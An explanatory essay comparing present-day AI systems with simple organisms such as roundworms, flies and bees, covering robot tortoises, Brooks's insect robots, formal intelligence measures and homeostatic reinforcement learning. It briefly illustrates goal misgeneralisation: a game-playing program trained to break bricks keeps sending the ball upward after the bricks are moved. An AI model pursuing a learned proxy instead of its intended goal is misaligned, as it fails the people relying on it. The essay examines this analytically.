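# How present-day AI compares with simple organisms in the complexity of its environments and goals

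## The comparison between AI systems and simple organisms

Researchers have compared artificial intelligence with simple organisms since the late 1940s, when a neurophysiologist in Bristol built two small robots that crawled towards lamps. The basic claim is that, like a worm or an insect, an AI system of a given period does a few things in a restricted setting for a fixed purpose. A simple organism here means any living thing from a single cell to an insect, which excludes mice and rats.

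Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, ranked the AI of their day below insects. In their view, the fruit fly navigates as well as the best autonomous vehicles on a minuscule fraction of the power. They also described AI systems as largely restricted in their domain of application. Theirs is a position paper, and it includes no measurements comparing the fly with the vehicles. It describes the systems of 2018, so whether AI is still narrow in late 2026 would need to be checked.

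The claim that AI is at the level of a worm combines separate claims about the environment a system deals with, the goals it pursues there, and how well it achieves them. A chess program can beat every living player, but it has one goal and an environment of 64 squares. A worm may search clumsily for an hour before it finds food, in surroundings that no one has fully described. The comparison could therefore be right about goals and badly wrong about environments, or the reverse.

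### A worm and a video game

The roundworm *C. elegans*, about a millimetre long, can be compared with a computer program that plays a simple video game. The worm is on a laboratory dish with a patch of bacteria, its food, at one side. In the program's game, a bat at the bottom of the screen knocks a ball up against a wall of bricks.

The worm and the program are both agents, meaning things, living or artificial, that sense their surroundings and act on them. The worm detects chemicals and bends its body. The program receives the picture on the screen and moves the bat left or right.

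The environment is everything outside the agent that affects what it senses and what its actions achieve. The worm's environment includes the smell of the bacteria, the temperature, the dampness of the surface and any other worms on the dish. The program's environment is the game's code, which determines where the ball goes and how many points a broken brick is worth. The colour of the laboratory walls isn't part of either environment, because it doesn't affect what either agent senses or achieves.

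A goal is a state of affairs that an agent's behaviour reliably brings about or maintains under varied conditions. A worm that feeds on bacteria will still tend to reach them if they are moved to the other side of the dish or a small obstacle is put in the way. A stone rolling downhill does not have the bottom as a goal in this sense, because a low wall stops it for good. The definition does not depend on what the worm feels or intends, so it can also be applied to machines.

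Reward is a narrower term for a number that scores what a learning system has just done. In the game, it might be the points gained since the last move. Reinforcement learning is training in which a system changes its behaviour to obtain more reward. The program starts with roughly random moves, makes the moves that tend to lead to points more often, and plays well after a great many games. No one gives the worm a score. Natural selection built most of its food-seeking into its body and nervous system, although the worm also learns a little in its lifetime.

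The outcome a program's behaviour reliably brings about can differ from the one it was rewarded for. A program rewarded for breaking bricks with a ball may learn to send the ball upwards if the bricks were always at the top of the screen during training. It may then keep sending the ball upwards after a programmer moves the bricks to the side.

### The organisms and the machines

Five organisms come up again and again in this comparison:

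- *E. coli*, a gut bacterium: one cell, no neurons, able to swim towards food.
- Slime mould, usually the species *Physarum polycephalum*: a single cell large enough to see, which creeps over surfaces and also has no neurons.
- *C. elegans*, the roundworm above, with 302 neurons.
- The fruit fly, with about 100,000 neurons in the rough figure that Sarma and colleagues use.
- The honeybee, with about a million neurons, which forages far from the hive and lives in a colony.

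On the other side stand four kinds of AI system. They overlap, since a robot can carry a language model:

- A game-playing agent learns to play one game or a family of games, often by reinforcement learning.
- A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and often images, to predict what comes next.
- An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that acts in many steps towards a task.
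- A robot has sensors and motors, so that its environment is the physical world.

The comparison depends heavily on which AI system and organism one compares. A program that plays a bat-and-ball video game is much easier to criticize as narrow than an AI agent with a web browser.

### From tortoises to insect robots

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, showed his two robots, Elmer and Elsie, to the press in December 1949 and called them tortoises. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland pieced together how they worked from the institute's archive, which held Walter's operating notes.

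A robot tortoise had a photocell, a touch switch under its shell, two motors and an amplifier with two vacuum tubes. In the dark, one motor drove it forward at half speed while the other kept turning the front wheel and photocell together, so it moved in loops. When moderate light reached the photocell, a relay stopped the steering motor and set the drive motor to full speed, and the tortoise moved towards the light. Its heading was usually a little off, so it drifted until it lost the light, then scanned again and found a better heading. The error shrank as it approached. Very bright light tripped another relay, which restarted the steering, and the tortoise veered away. If the shell hit something, the switch fed the amplifier's output back into its input, which made the amplifier oscillate. The tortoise then butted and turned, unaffected by light, until it was clear.

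What was simple here was the number of parts. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, counted two receptors, two nerve cells and two effectors (the motors). He did not think the behaviour was simple, and that was the point of the exercise. His hypothesis was that a brain's abilities come less from the number of its units than from the ways they connect. Two cells, A and B, already allow seven conditions:

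- neither is active;
- A alone is active;
- B alone is active;
- both are active independently;
- A drives B;
- B drives A;
- each drives the other.

He estimated that 1,000 elements can be connected in about 10<sup>300,000</sup> patterns. If each of the million ordered pairs of elements can be either joined or not, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> patterns, or about 10<sup>301,030</sup>, which is roughly his figure.

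Walter noticed that an observer can identify the first four of those conditions by watching, but has to interfere with the machine to tell what is driving what. His own demonstrations show how watching alone can mislead. A tortoise on its way to a lamp would shove light obstacles aside until they sometimes stood neatly against the wall, and he warned in his notes that this result came from elementary reflexes. He was less careful in interpreting how the robot behaved at a mirror. Its headlamp went out whenever its photocell caught a light, so its reflection made the lamp flicker, which Walter thought a biologist would accept as self-recognition in an animal. Holland re-examined the photograph that seems to record this and found a simpler explanation. Elsie was carrying a lit candle to trace her path, and the trace looks like repeated approaches to the candle's reflection, each ending in a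 bump against the glass.

The tortoise's environment was also simpler than it looked. The tortoise roamed a real room, but only light, contact and slope affected what it did. Walter remarked that two photocells would make it a better "self-directing missile" and a worse "animal". It would pursue a single goal more competently by holding its course more closely, but someone would have to aim it first, and it would no longer explore.

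The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg developed the idea on paper in *Vehicles* (1984), which describes fourteen kinds of imaginary machine. The simplest has one sensor connected to one motor. With two sensors and two motors, the vehicle's behaviour depends on the wiring. If each sensor is connected to the motor on its own side, so that a stronger signal means a faster wheel, the vehicle turns away from a light. If the wires are crossed, it turns towards the light and speeds up. Braitenberg called these behaviours fear and aggression. His point was that a few wires are enough to make an onlooker use psychological words. Shalizi's review of the book, *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, singles out what Braitenberg called the law of "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis", which is that designing a mechanism that does something is easier than working out how nature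 does it. Inferring rich goals from rich behaviour, in a bee or a chatbot, is analysis and therefore the harder task.

Wilson (1986), in *Knowledge Growth in an Artificial Animal*, moved the work into simulation and coined the word "animat" for a simulated animal. He held that the essence of intelligence is what animals show when they survive in real environments, so even a simulated animal in a simple world can teach us something if the simulation keeps the animal's survival problems. He used a simple world, gave the animat as little information in advance as he could, and measured how fast its performance improved and how well it generalised from what it perceived. Walter's tortoises, by contrast, had learned nothing. Later workers in this line described the animat's one goal as homeostasis, which means keeping internal quantities such as energy within the limits needed to stay alive. A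 weakness of Wilson's approach is that the person who writes the simulation decides what the survival problems are.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, based a research programme on the comparison, aiming to build machines with the abilities of insects first and then add to them. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued from the timing of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago. Humans in roughly their present form appeared 2.5 million years ago by his dates, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He reasoned that if moving and sensing in a changing world took nearly all that time to evolve, they must be the hard part, and language and reasoning are "rather simple" once those abilities are in place. He considered the alternative that symbols were the key invention and that AI researchers could start from them, but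 replied that robots that worked from symbolic descriptions of the world had performed worse than his own.

Those robots ran on layers of simple behaviours. Two of them, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars with four sensors that could each detect only whether something was there. The lowest layer steered the car away from obstacles or stopped it, the next made it wander, and the top one made it follow anything that moved. The whole program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates. The cars chased things while keeping a little distance from them, although no layer contained an instruction to do both. Brooks stressed that such behaviour only seems goal-directed, since the parts have no such goal. By the definition above, the chase still counts as a goal if it persists when conditions change.

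Brooks put very simple machines in ordinary rooms, whereas game-playing programs have usually been complex systems in simple environments. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, a look back at Brooks's 1991 paper of the same name, notes that Brooks wanted to exclude both engineered environments and explicit internal representations from the experiments.

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted much of Brooks's argument. He imagined an insect that feeds on sugar among slow predators, with separate activities for feeding, moving, running away and stopping short, each switched on or off by local conditions. The insect would seem to choose between many goals without ever predicting the effects of its actions. Kirsh doubted that this approach could lead to higher abilities, because at some point a creature needs concepts. A creature with the concept *red*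 can pick out what two red things share and consider that a third might be red too. He thought that composing a sentence takes concepts, and people do it in a fraction of a second, so concepts cannot be a slow addition to an insect's abilities. He was sure that praying mantises have no concepts, but he did not test this. Language models have since started with language rather than insect-like behaviour. They learn from text and need no body, so their strengths and gaps need not match an insect's.

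### The evidence that bears on the claim

Since the builders simplified different things, no single kind of evidence is enough to compare AI systems with simple organisms. Theory can give "a more complex environment" a definite meaning, or show that two environments have no common scale, but it contains no facts about actual organisms such as bees. Those facts come from observing organisms, which usually also shows that they were underestimated at the start. Observation reveals less about the mechanisms behind their behavior, for the reasons that Walter and Braitenberg gave.

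The most direct comparisons come from controlled experiments that give a machine a test designed for animals. Experimenters can change the conditions one at a time to distinguish pursuit of a goal from a habit that happens to work in one setting. The results apply only to that test, however, and the machine may be at a disadvantage if the test requires a body or senses suited to the animal. Estimates of computing power and simulations of nervous systems can help show whether a machine has the capacity to do what a worm or a fly does, but not whether it actually does it.

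Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored results, are the best evidence on whether the gap is closing, because successive systems take the same test. However, few benchmarks include an insect's score for comparison. Records of AI agents and robots in use show which environments these systems encounter and how they behave outside tests, but the conditions are uncontrolled and the records often come from the companies that sell the systems. Experts can weigh all of this evidence together, but because their judgements mostly rest on the same evidence, agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

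## Theory: how to measure the complexity of an environment

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, credits this definition to his 1993 book. He added that, other things being equal, a system is more intelligent if it can achieve more complex goals or achieve goals in more complex environments.

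*Structure of Intelligence* (Goertzel, 1993) started from a phrase by Winkless and Browning, for whom intelligence meant behaving appropriately under unpredictable conditions. Goertzel argued that being well adapted isn't enough for intelligence, since a cockroach is probably better adapted to its environment than we are to ours. Skill in one setting isn't enough either. The machines of 1993 could play championship chess and diagnose diseases, but none could walk through the streets of New York, which rats do with little difficulty. He thought chess was a very predictable environment compared with ours because it consists of arrangements of a few kinds of piece.

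Goertzel formalised intelligence using a number, A, that measures how appropriate an agent's state is in a given situation. Intelligence is then the ability to maximise A across unpredictable environments. But if A is the same whatever the agent does, every agent maximises it. To account for the complexity of goals, he therefore multiplied an agent's success at maximising A by the computational difficulty of maximising it, and took the highest product over all possible versions of A.

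He called an environment unpredictable if a lot of information about its past gives only a little information about its future. He also distinguished exact events from patterns, and conjectured that events in ecosystems and societies are far less predictable than patterns. For example, nobody can predict where a particular bacterium will be in an hour, but the smell of bacteria is still a good guide to where food is. He conceded that he knew of no way to use this definition to estimate the intelligence of any actual thing.

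### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned a similar idea into a formula. Their starting point was that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π (pi) is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed, done and received as reward so far, and gives the probability of each possible next action.
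- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, which lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
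- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment in E, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

Kolmogorov complexity measures regularity rather than size. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print a zero a trillion times, whereas a long, irregular string has a high K because no program much shorter than the string itself can print it.

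Suppose there are only three environments, with K of 2, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024. Agent A gets the full reward of 1 in the two-bit environment and nothing in the others, so it scores 0.25. Agent B gets nothing in the two-bit environment and the full reward in the other two, so it scores 1/32 + 1/1,024, or about 0.032. B succeeds in two environments, both more complex than A's, but A's score is nearly eight times as high. An agent would need to get the full reward in 256 ten-bit environments to match A.

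The measure therefore favours competence in simple worlds. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains this weighting as a way to encourage agents to apply Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. Legg and Hutter point out that we can't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many, and that intelligence tests already rely on the razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. Nobody would mark 58 as correct, although the polynomial 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers and gives 58 next.

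As a result, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low. It does extremely well in one environment, which has a small weight, and poorly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions. Nine times out of ten it picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This learner would play chess very badly, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

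By the same reasoning, a roundworm, which learns a little, might also outscore Deep Blue. This is only a guess, because the formula covers every environment a computer could simulate, while a worm's nervous system is built for the chemicals and textures that worms encounter. Legg and Hutter raise the same problem for people, whose brains are largely specialised for human senses, and suggest that a human's universal intelligence may not be very high.

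An environment can be complex without being difficult, which matters when comparing machines with organisms. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The agent could never predict what it would see next, but it could succeed by doing nothing. They suggest that a problem is hard if its simplest good solution is complex. They still weight environments by the complexity of the environment itself, because Occam's razor applies to models of the world rather than to solutions.

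Second, the formula has no separate symbol for goals. The environment issues the rewards, and the agent's goal is to collect them, so changing the goal means changing μ. We therefore can't use the formula to determine whether an AI system falls short of a worm because its environment is too simple or because its goals are.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding the shortest program for an environment requires knowing which of the shorter candidates eventually finish running, and no general method can determine that. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes a substitute called the Speed Prior, which gives more weight to environments that a computer can produce quickly. This is easier to work with, but an environment with a short program then counts as less simple if the program takes a long time to run.

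### The choice of reference machine

A reference machine is in effect a programming language, and the length of a program depends on the language. A language with a built-in command for chess would make chess a very simple environment. Legg and Hutter didn't think this mattered much. Any universal machine can simulate any other by running a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to K. They expected that length to be small for any reasonable machine.

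A few extra bits hardly matter in a description a million bits long, but they can matter a lot to the score, which weights each environment by 2<sup>−K</sup>. Adding eight bits to K divides the weight by 256. If another machine gives the three environments in the earlier example K of 10, 5 and 2 instead of 2, 5 and 10, no length changes by more than eight bits. Yet agent A now scores about 0.001 and agent B about 0.281, which reverses their ranking.

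Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a much stronger result. (Hutter is also a co-author of the original measure.) Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any behaviour that a computer can carry out, for example doing nothing.
2. Define an environment that works normally as long as the agent does nothing, and pays zero reward for ever once it does anything else.
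3. Choose a reference machine on which the program for this environment is very short, so that the environment has almost all of the weight.
4. An agent that does nothing now scores close to the maximum.

The same problem affects Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which gets the highest possible score if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. If we instead build AIXI with a machine that punishes every departure from some terrible behaviour, AIXI will stick to that behaviour as long as it expects even a tiny reward for doing so. Its score, measured with the original machine, can then be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the intelligence score is entirely subjective.

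The distance between this perverse machine and an ordinary one depends on the direction of measurement. If the tiny reward is one thousandth of the maximum, the perverse machine needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The ordinary machine needs many more bits to imitate the perverse one, because it has to store the whole behaviour that the perverse machine enforces.

Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural, and defenders of the measure can reply that nobody would choose one, but no one has a good test for which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe how Müller tried in 2010 to find one by looking at how easily machines imitate each other. He failed because the quantity he was looking for doesn't exist. We could require a machine to have a short translator to some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard.

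*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with pure prediction, where changing the machine changes the number of mistakes only by a constant. A predictor sees the right answer each time, so it can correct a bad starting assumption. But an agent that wrongly believes an action to be disastrous may never try it, and so may never learn that the belief is wrong.

I think the reversal of A and B is the more relevant problem for comparing worms with AI, because it can happen without a perverse machine. Soil would measure as simpler than a website in a language with short commands for diffusing chemicals, but as more complex in a language with short commands for text and links.

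### Weighting environments by relevance

Even if we agreed on a machine, we might not care about average performance over every possible world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in a car controlled by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but passengers don't need it to do well in those.

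Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed a measure that he thought was closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised. He called it pragmatic general intelligence. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, gives the formula as:

Π(π) = Σ<sub>μ, g, T</sub> ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ<sub>g,μ</sub>(|T|) × V<sub>μ,g,T</sub><sup>π</sup>

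Here π and μ are the agent and the environment, as before, and Π is the agent's score. A goal, g, is treated by Goertzel as a rule for turning a history into rewards. T is a stretch of time and |T| is its length. V is the reward the agent can expect from pursuing goal g in environment μ during T. The weight ν(μ) (nu) is how much the environment counts, and γ(g, μ) (gamma) is how much the goal counts in that environment. τ (tau) is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a time of that length and 0 if it doesn't. For example, τ would be 0 for judging a chess player after one second.

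The weights don't have to favour simple worlds. If we weight the three environments 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, agent A scores 0.1 and agent B scores 0.9. Goals now have weights too. Suppose that in a worm's soil, finding food has a weight of 0.7 and avoiding heat 0.3. A robot that always finds food and never avoids heat would score 0.7 there, and we could see that it falls short on a goal rather than on the environment.

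Goertzel also defined an efficient version of the measure, which divides the agent's success by the resources it used. This version would favour the fruit fly in Sarma and colleagues' comparison with autonomous vehicles, because the fly uses far less power. He also defined intellectual breadth as the entropy of an agent's success, which measures how evenly the success is spread over different combinations of environment, goal and time. An agent that succeeds in only one combination has a breadth of 0 bits, and one that does equally well in eight equally weighted combinations has a breadth of 3 bits. Breadth is largely independent of how well the agent does, so a mediocre organism could have greater breadth than a superb chess program.

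This approach requires someone to choose the weights, and that choice can decide the result. The roundworm will do very well if we weight environments by how often roundworms encounter them, but an AI agent with a browser will probably win if we weight them by how often office workers do. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same weakness, but the choice is hidden in its reference machine, whereas Goertzel's weights are explicit and can be debated.

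### Features that make an environment hard

A cruder method, which doesn't need the shortest program for a patch of soil, is to list the features that make an environment hard for an agent and compare environments on each one:

- Number of states: how many different situations the environment can be in.
- Partial observability: the condition in which the agent's senses show only part of the state of its environment. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, note that AI researchers commonly assume that the agent can observe everything, and that this is rarely true in practice.
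- Randomness: how often the same action in the same state has different results.
- Change over time: whether what worked last month still works.
- Other agents: whether anything else in the environment pursues goals of its own, especially opposing ones.
- Delay: how long it takes before the consequences of an action arrive.
- Openness: whether the agent can meet situations that nobody listed in advance.

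Legg and Hutter illustrate delayed reward with a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest, which earns a small reward each turn, or climb, which earns nothing that turn but lets it slide down for a larger reward on the next. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for the same two turns. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, except when it occasionally climbs at random.

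The table compares a game of chess, the patch of soil where a roundworm lives, and a web browser connected to the internet. The scores are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Feature | Chess | Patch of soil | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | medium | high | high |
| Partial observability | low | high | high |
| Randomness | low | high | medium |
| Change over time | low | medium | high |
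| Other agents | medium | medium | high |
| Delay | high | low | high |
| Openness | low | medium | high |

A chessboard has at most 13<sup>64</sup> states, or about 10<sup>71</sup>, because each of its 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece. Most of these arrangements are illegal. A web browser has far more states, since a single text box that accepts 1,000 characters from a set of 100 can hold 10<sup>2,000</sup> different texts. The number for soil depends on how finely we describe the grains and the water between them, so we can't really say whether soil or the browser has more states.

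Chess and soil both rate "medium" for other agents, but for different reasons. Chess has only one opponent, who chooses every move to worsen the player's position. The soil contains many other creatures, most of which pay no attention to any particular worm. Feedback can take longer in chess, where a player may learn only at the end of the game that an early pawn move was a mistake, while a worm can tell within seconds whether a turn has led it towards a stronger smell, even if the food is still far away.

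The browser is at least as hard as chess on every feature, which makes sense because one can play chess in a browser. The other two pairs have no clear order. Soil is harder than chess on five features, but chess has longer delays. The browser is harder than soil on four features, but soil is more random.

We could force an order by giving 1 point for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. Chess then gets 11 points, soil 16 and the browser 20. But if delay counts four times as much as the other features, chess overtakes soil by 20 points to 19. If randomness counts six times as much, soil overtakes the browser by 31 to 30. These are fairly heavy weights, so the order isn't completely arbitrary, but we can't work out from the environments themselves what the weights should be.

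The claim that AI systems work in simpler environments than worms do is therefore mostly right for chess programs but much harder to defend for AI agents that use a browser. An agent can operate in a complex environment and still do badly there. And an agent that only has to copy one number from a web page avoids most of the difficulties in the table, as it would in Legg and Hutter's environment where every action earns full reward.

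### Simple strategies and the part of the world an organism senses

Roundworms do well in soil with 302 neurons, even though soil looks demanding in the table. Crosby and Shevlin's explanation is that an organism with simple goals in a stable environment can thrive by simple strategies, which they call the "Resilient Idiot" approach. Their examples are nematodes (the group that includes the roundworm) and shellfish that stay in one place. They make this claim in a short commentary on another researcher's definition of intelligence, and they don't test it.

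I think it's defensible to call soil "stable", even though its moisture, temperature and food all vary, if the word refers to the relationships the worm depends on. The food moves, but the smell of bacteria still indicates food, so a worm that turns towards the smell doesn't have to model the rest of the soil. Most of the soil's complexity is irrelevant to feeding, although some of it may matter for other goals, such as surviving a drought.

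Crosby and Shevlin contrast the nematode with two other kinds of agent. A "Resilient Expert", such as a bee, also rarely runs into trouble, but only because it has devoted a lot of resources to knowledge and backup methods. A bee can navigate by landmarks, by the sun, by the polarisation of light when the sky is overcast, and by tracking its own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius", such as a brilliant composer who can't reliably feed himself, achieves something impressive but copes badly when knowledge or resources run short. Crosby and Shevlin think most people are fragile geniuses, since few of us could obtain food or build shelter without the culture and technology around us.

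Deep Blue seems close to an extreme case of the fragile genius. Its methods are powerful, but Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, it would be useless until people reworked it, while Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player. A worm can also look narrow, but in its case this is because its methods are simple, and they keep working under the conditions it usually meets.

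The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes that the function of cognition is to enable an organism to deal with the complexity of its environment, which he calls the environmental complexity thesis. If he is right, a bee's elaborate navigation is some evidence that foraging far from the hive is a complex problem.

The inference is weaker in the other direction. A shellfish lives among waves, predators and changing tides, and its shell protects it from much of this. Bacteria live in the same soil as the roundworm and have no neurons. So an organism with little cognition may still live in a complex environment, if it can cope by other means or if most of the complexity doesn't affect its survival. We can also infer less from the thesis about machines, because engineers decide what an AI system can do and may give it far more or far less ability than its task requires.

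An organism also senses only part of the world. A bee can use the polarisation of skylight, which a person in the same meadow doesn't notice. Enactivism, a theory in cognitive science, goes further and holds that an organism brings about its own environment through the way it senses and moves. On that view, it makes little sense to ask how complex a patch of soil is without saying for which organism. Goertzel similarly suggested in 1993 that a creature that can live in 77 dimensions might find our environment as predictable as we find chess.

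The measure should also count things that affect the agent but that it can't sense. A worm can't sense that a gardener will dig up its patch tomorrow, but the digging will still affect it. An AI agent on a shopping site can't see the shop's stock records, but they determine whether its order goes through. An agent that reads only the page's text senses less of the shop than a person who also sees the pictures, but either of them can end up paying for the wrong shoes.

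## Theory: what goals are and where they come from

Most people would say that a worm searching for bacteria and a chess program trying to win both have simple goals. But the word "simple" runs together four questions about an agent:

- How many things does it have to balance? A chess program only has to win. A worm has to eat, but it also has to avoid overheating and drying out.
- How far ahead does its goal reach? Some goals need only the right reaction now, while others need steps that pay off hours or months later.
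- Can it form new goals, or does it keep the ones it started with?
- Does its own existence depend on success? A worm that never finds food starves. A chess program that loses can play again.

An agent's goals can be simple in one respect and demanding in another. Deep Blue had only one goal, but it had to choose moves whose value might not show until much later in the game. A worm has several needs and meets most of them by reacting to what it senses now. An AI agent that books a holiday has to weigh prices, dates and the customer's dislike of early flights, perhaps for an hour, but nothing happens to the agent if the holiday goes badly. AI systems' goals may therefore be more complex than a worm's in how much planning ahead they require, but simpler in how failure affects the agent.

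A new goal can be a subgoal, which serves a goal the organism or AI system already had, or a final goal, which is pursued for its own sake. A worm that learns to follow an unfamiliar smell to food has acquired a new subgoal, and so has the AI agent when it decides to look up the airport's opening hours. It is much more contentious whether an AI system can acquire a new final goal.

### Maximising a reward and keeping a balance

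In reinforcement learning, engineers specify what the system should achieve through its reward. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected value of:

Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> R(t)

R(t) is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one if γ is 0.9, and about 90% if γ is 0.99. So γ roughly measures how far into the future the goal extends. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, as with the agent that stays at the bottom of Legg and Hutter's playground slide.

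Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, has proposed with three colleagues that maximising total reward may be enough to explain intelligence, according to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). But the proposal leaves open what the reward is. In the bat-and-ball video game, the hundredth brick can earn as many points as the first, whereas an animal that has just eaten needs food less.

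Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out a reward that depends on the state of the body. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as energy or temperature, has a set point, its ideal level. The animal's "drive", D, is its distance from all the set points together:

D(H) = (Σ<sub>i</sub> |s<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>i</sub>|<sup>n</sup>)<sup>1/m</sup>

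H is the animal's internal state, h<sub>i</sub> is the current level of quantity i, and s<sub>i</sub> is its set point. The numbers n and m determine how deviations translate into drive. If both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. (The paper says this happens when both are 1, but in that case D is just the sum of the deviations.) A meal or other outcome, K, changes the state from H to H + K, and the reward is the fall in drive:

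r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of energy and 3 units too cold. Its distance from the set point is √(4² + 3²) = 5. It eats a meal that supplies 4 units of energy. Only the temperature deviation remains, so the distance falls to 3 and the reward is +2. A second meal of the same size leaves the animal with 4 units too much energy, so the distance returns to 5 and the reward is −2. A third meal would give a reward of about −3.5. An agent with a fixed reward of +2 per meal would keep eating for as long as there was food.

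The needs also affect each other. The animal's first meal would have earned +4 instead of +2 if the animal had been at the right temperature, and only about +0.8 if it had been 10 units too cold. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this effect because a strong need tends to suppress interest in unrelated rewards. Hunger, for example, inhibits sexual behaviour.

Straight-line distance is easy to calculate, but it doesn't fit everything animals do. With this measure, if energy is the only need, a unit of food is worth 1 however hungry the animal is. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, a unit of food is worth 7 to an animal that is four units short and 3 to one that is two units short. This agrees with experiments in which hungrier rats worked harder for food.

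The animal in this theory still maximises a reward, so homeostasis and reward maximisation aren't opposites. Keramati and Gutkin proved that if the animal discounts the future, the behaviour that maximises its total reward also minimises its total discounted deviation from the set point. The reason is easiest to see in separate steps. If D<sub>0</sub>, D<sub>1</sub>, D<sub>2</sub> and so on are the successive drives, then:

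Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> (D<sub>t</sub> − D<sub>t+1</sub>) = D<sub>0</sub> − (1 − γ)(D<sub>1</sub> + γD<sub>2</sub> + γ²D<sub>3</sub> + …)

The animal can't change D<sub>0</sub>, its drive at the start. It can only increase the total reward by reducing the later drives.

Without discounting, the total reward over any period is the starting drive minus the final drive, regardless of what happens in between. Our animal could eat at once and go from a distance of 5 to 3, for a reward of +2. Or it could let itself deteriorate to a distance of 100 and then recover to 3, for −95 + 97, which is also +2, although a real animal would probably die before recovering. If γ is 0.9, the recovery counts for only 87.3, and the second route totals −7.7.

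A homeostatic goal can lead an animal to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature was clear on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents with the homeostatic reward learned to do the same.

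What an animal pursues can still differ from what its body needs. Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the benefit of food from its taste. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy, and on their account animals seek it because they overestimate its benefit. The program that keeps sending the ball to the top of the screen after someone has moved the bricks makes a similar mistake.

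The theory concerns animals with a hypothalamus, the part of the brain that helps regulate the body's internal state, and much of the evidence comes from rats. It doesn't show that a worm or a bacterium calculates a drive. Homeostasis is also possible without a living body. Engineers can write the same reward into a program, as in the nutrition study, and other researchers have tested whether language models can keep several quantities in balance. A homeostatic goal can be simple, since a thermostat only keeps one quantity near a set point.

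The main remaining difference is where the set points come from. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution tunes an animal's set points, while an engineer chooses a machine's.

### The case that AI has no goals of its own

Daeyeol Lee, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks this difference is decisive. According to The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021), his book *Birth of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the ability of living things to solve complex problems in a variety of environments in order to replicate themselves. Present-day AI isn't truly intelligent by this definition, because it solves problems that humans have chosen, for humans' benefit.

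Lee compares AI to someone who acts on another's behalf. Genes change too slowly to respond to events within an animal's lifetime, so much of the work falls to a brain that can learn. People in turn leave some of their work to AI. Brains sometimes pursue rewards that don't help the genes, as in addiction, but natural selection eliminates brains that prevent their genes from replicating. Lee thinks humans will stay in charge of AI as long as computers don't physically reproduce themselves.

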